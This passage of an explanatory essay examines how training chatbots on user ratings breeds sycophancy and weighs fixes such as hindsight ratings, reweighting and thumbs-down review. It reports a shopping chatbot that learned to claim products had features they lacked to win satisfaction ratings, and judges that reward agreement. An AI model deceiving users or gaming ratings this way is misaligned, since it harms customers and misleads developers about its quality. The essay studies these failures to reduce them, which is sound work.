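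Liang and colleagues tried this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, which the customer had to ask about. They scored each customer's choice by its true utility to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.67.

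The training ratings came from a large language model, not people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the conversation. In one set of runs, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71 because it had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings scored lower on satisfaction (0.41) but higher on utility (0.18). Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

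Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had to find a product that met an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution on a television. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

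| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the hindsight-trained chatbot, so they may be more informative about a chatbot that hasn't been trained to maximise them.

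This is good evidence that hindsight can correct mistaken expectations, but weaker evidence about pride or wishful thinking. Participants had no plan of their own to defend, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact that they learned within minutes. Training on hindsight also made only a slight difference on a separate test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model's answers shift with a user's preferences. The model scored 0.667 (lower is better), compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.685 before either kind of training.

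Many outcomes take much longer to arrive. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead, but by their formula this can happen slowly. If each month matters 95% as much as the month before, ratings given after a year could still miss up to 54% of the largest possible difference between two plans, and ratings given after three years could miss up to 16%. They acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

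Real outcomes also show only what happened after the choice a person made. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, and a bookkeeper who stays in her job won't learn how her bakery would have done. A simulation can show the outcome of the other choice, but only if it is realistic. If it is too optimistic about new bakeries, evaluators will reward overly optimistic advice.

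Some people don't change their minds even after things go badly. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which Claude users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. Some lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, but most still held those beliefs. If asked for a later rating, these users would probably have given another thumbs-up.

### Weighing ratings by whether the user was right

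A developer can also keep askers' existing ratings and change how much each one counts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to criticism, and what the message was about. The developer would then check where raters favour agreement, and reweight the data so that this preference isn't concentrated where users need correction.

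This would keep askers' judgements in the many cases where nothing suggests they were wrong. It could also help with another problem. When most users' claims are valid, even sensible raters will often prefer agreement, and a reward model may learn from this that agreement is good in general. Giving more weight to examples in which raters preferred a justified correction would teach the model that agreement is not always better.

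To counter raters' bias toward answers that agree with false claims, a developer has to reduce the weight of ratings that favor those answers relative to ratings that favor corrections. Suppose that in 100 comparisons involving false claims, raters chose the agreeing answer 60 times and the correction 40 times. Doubling the weight of all 100 leaves the split at 60% to 40% and gives this biased group more influence. If each of the 60 instead counts for a third as much, they are worth 20 and the correction wins by two to one, but the developer has then overruled most of the raters.

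Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on reweighted data, so we can't tell from their study how much reweighting would help. Reweighting also depends on a grader that can tell whether users are right, as does Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreeing with false claims. The grader has no information about an asker's life beyond the transcript, so it could label a claim unsupported when the asker has good private evidence for it. The developer would then discount a well-informed rating.

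### Automated judges can reward agreement too

Automated judges with well-meant instructions can also reward agreement, so replacing human raters with them does not by itself solve the problem. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment on one small model, judges that promoted values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.95 percentage points compared with judges that promoted the opposite values.

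Of the 20 values, supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points. Its instructions were to mark down answers that "challenge the user's position". Narrative integrity came next at 4.66, followed by social harmony at 3.97. The instructions for another value, user-centricity, were to reward answers that treated users as the authority on their own situation.

About a third of the average difference arose because the opposite instructions made models less agreeable than a neutral judge did. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on human ratings, so the experiment can't show whether people or automated judges reward agreement more.

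A judge can also pass on a bias without any such instruction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that when a model judges answers, habits from its own training can enter the ratings and spread to the next model. Giving the judge more information about the asker, to replace some of the asker's knowledge, might also make it agree inappropriately more often. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a question, 14 chatbots agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often on average. However, those chatbots were answering questions, not judging answers.

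Developers can look for these problems before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their 20 values by checking which ones led an automated judge to prefer sycophantic answers. A developer could use the same check to find faulty instructions, then rewrite them to reward, for example, sympathy for the user's feelings instead of support for the user's views.

### Using thumbs-downs to find faults

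A developer could stop rewarding answers for thumbs-ups and have a reviewer examine the conversation behind each thumbs-down to decide whether the answer was at fault. The developer would turn confirmed faults into test cases or training examples with a corrected answer, and complaints about sound answers would not affect training.

This keeps one of askers' main advantages, their ability to notice that a chatbot has misunderstood a request or that its code doesn't run. Their stake can still affect what they report, but it no longer determines what the model learns. OpenAI already uses users' reports of factual errors to choose conversations for testing new models.

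People's written remarks may be more useful than their button ratings. Some Claude users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted returned to the same conversation and said so. A developer could search for such remarks whether or not the user left a rating.

The main weakness of this method is that it tends to miss errors that please people. Suppose 200 flawed answers annoy their users and 800 please them, and that 5% of the annoyed users click thumbs-down but only 0.1% of the pleased ones do. Reviewers will receive ten of the annoying errors and probably one or none of the pleasing ones, though the pleasing ones are four times as common. To find more of them, reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of conversations, including some with thumbs-ups, and run launch checks for sycophancy like those OpenAI has adopted.

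The method also fails if managers treat a low rate of thumbs-downs as a goal. A chatbot can avoid thumbs-downs by never pointing out problems in people's plans, so training it directly to reduce thumbs-downs would again encourage it to agree.

### One conversation under three methods

Suppose the developer has the bookkeeper's conversation about the bakery, in which she preferred the answer that praised her plan to the one that warned her about her savings. If the developer trains on her choice without adjusting it, the training rewards the praise. The numbers below are invented.

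When asked narrow questions, she gives the praise five out of five for understanding her and the warning three, noting that the warning didn't account for the cafés' standing orders. An accountant reads her note and gives the praise two out of five for accuracy and the warning four. If the developer adds the scores, the answers tie at seven. If the developer requires at least three for accuracy, only the warning qualifies. Her note also suggests a better answer than either, which would ask what sales she already expects before judging whether eight months is enough.

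With simulated hindsight, the developer simulates what might happen after each answer. After the praise, the asker resigns and opens the bakery. After the warning, she tries a weekend stall while still drawing her salary. She compares 100 pairs of simulated outcomes and prefers the warning's outcome in 70, which gives the warning a reward advantage of ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. But this simulation omits the standing orders. When the developer adds them, opening at once works out better, and she prefers the warning's outcome in only 45 pairs, which gives the praise an advantage of about 0.20.

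With reweighting, the result depends on how the grader labels her belief that eight months of savings will be enough. If the grader calls the belief unsupported, the praise counts as inappropriate agreement, and the developer cuts the weight of her choice to a third. If the grader calls it contested, because experienced bakers disagree, her choice may keep its full weight and still reward the praise. The standing orders might justify the second label, but she never mentioned them in the conversation, so the grader can't consider them.
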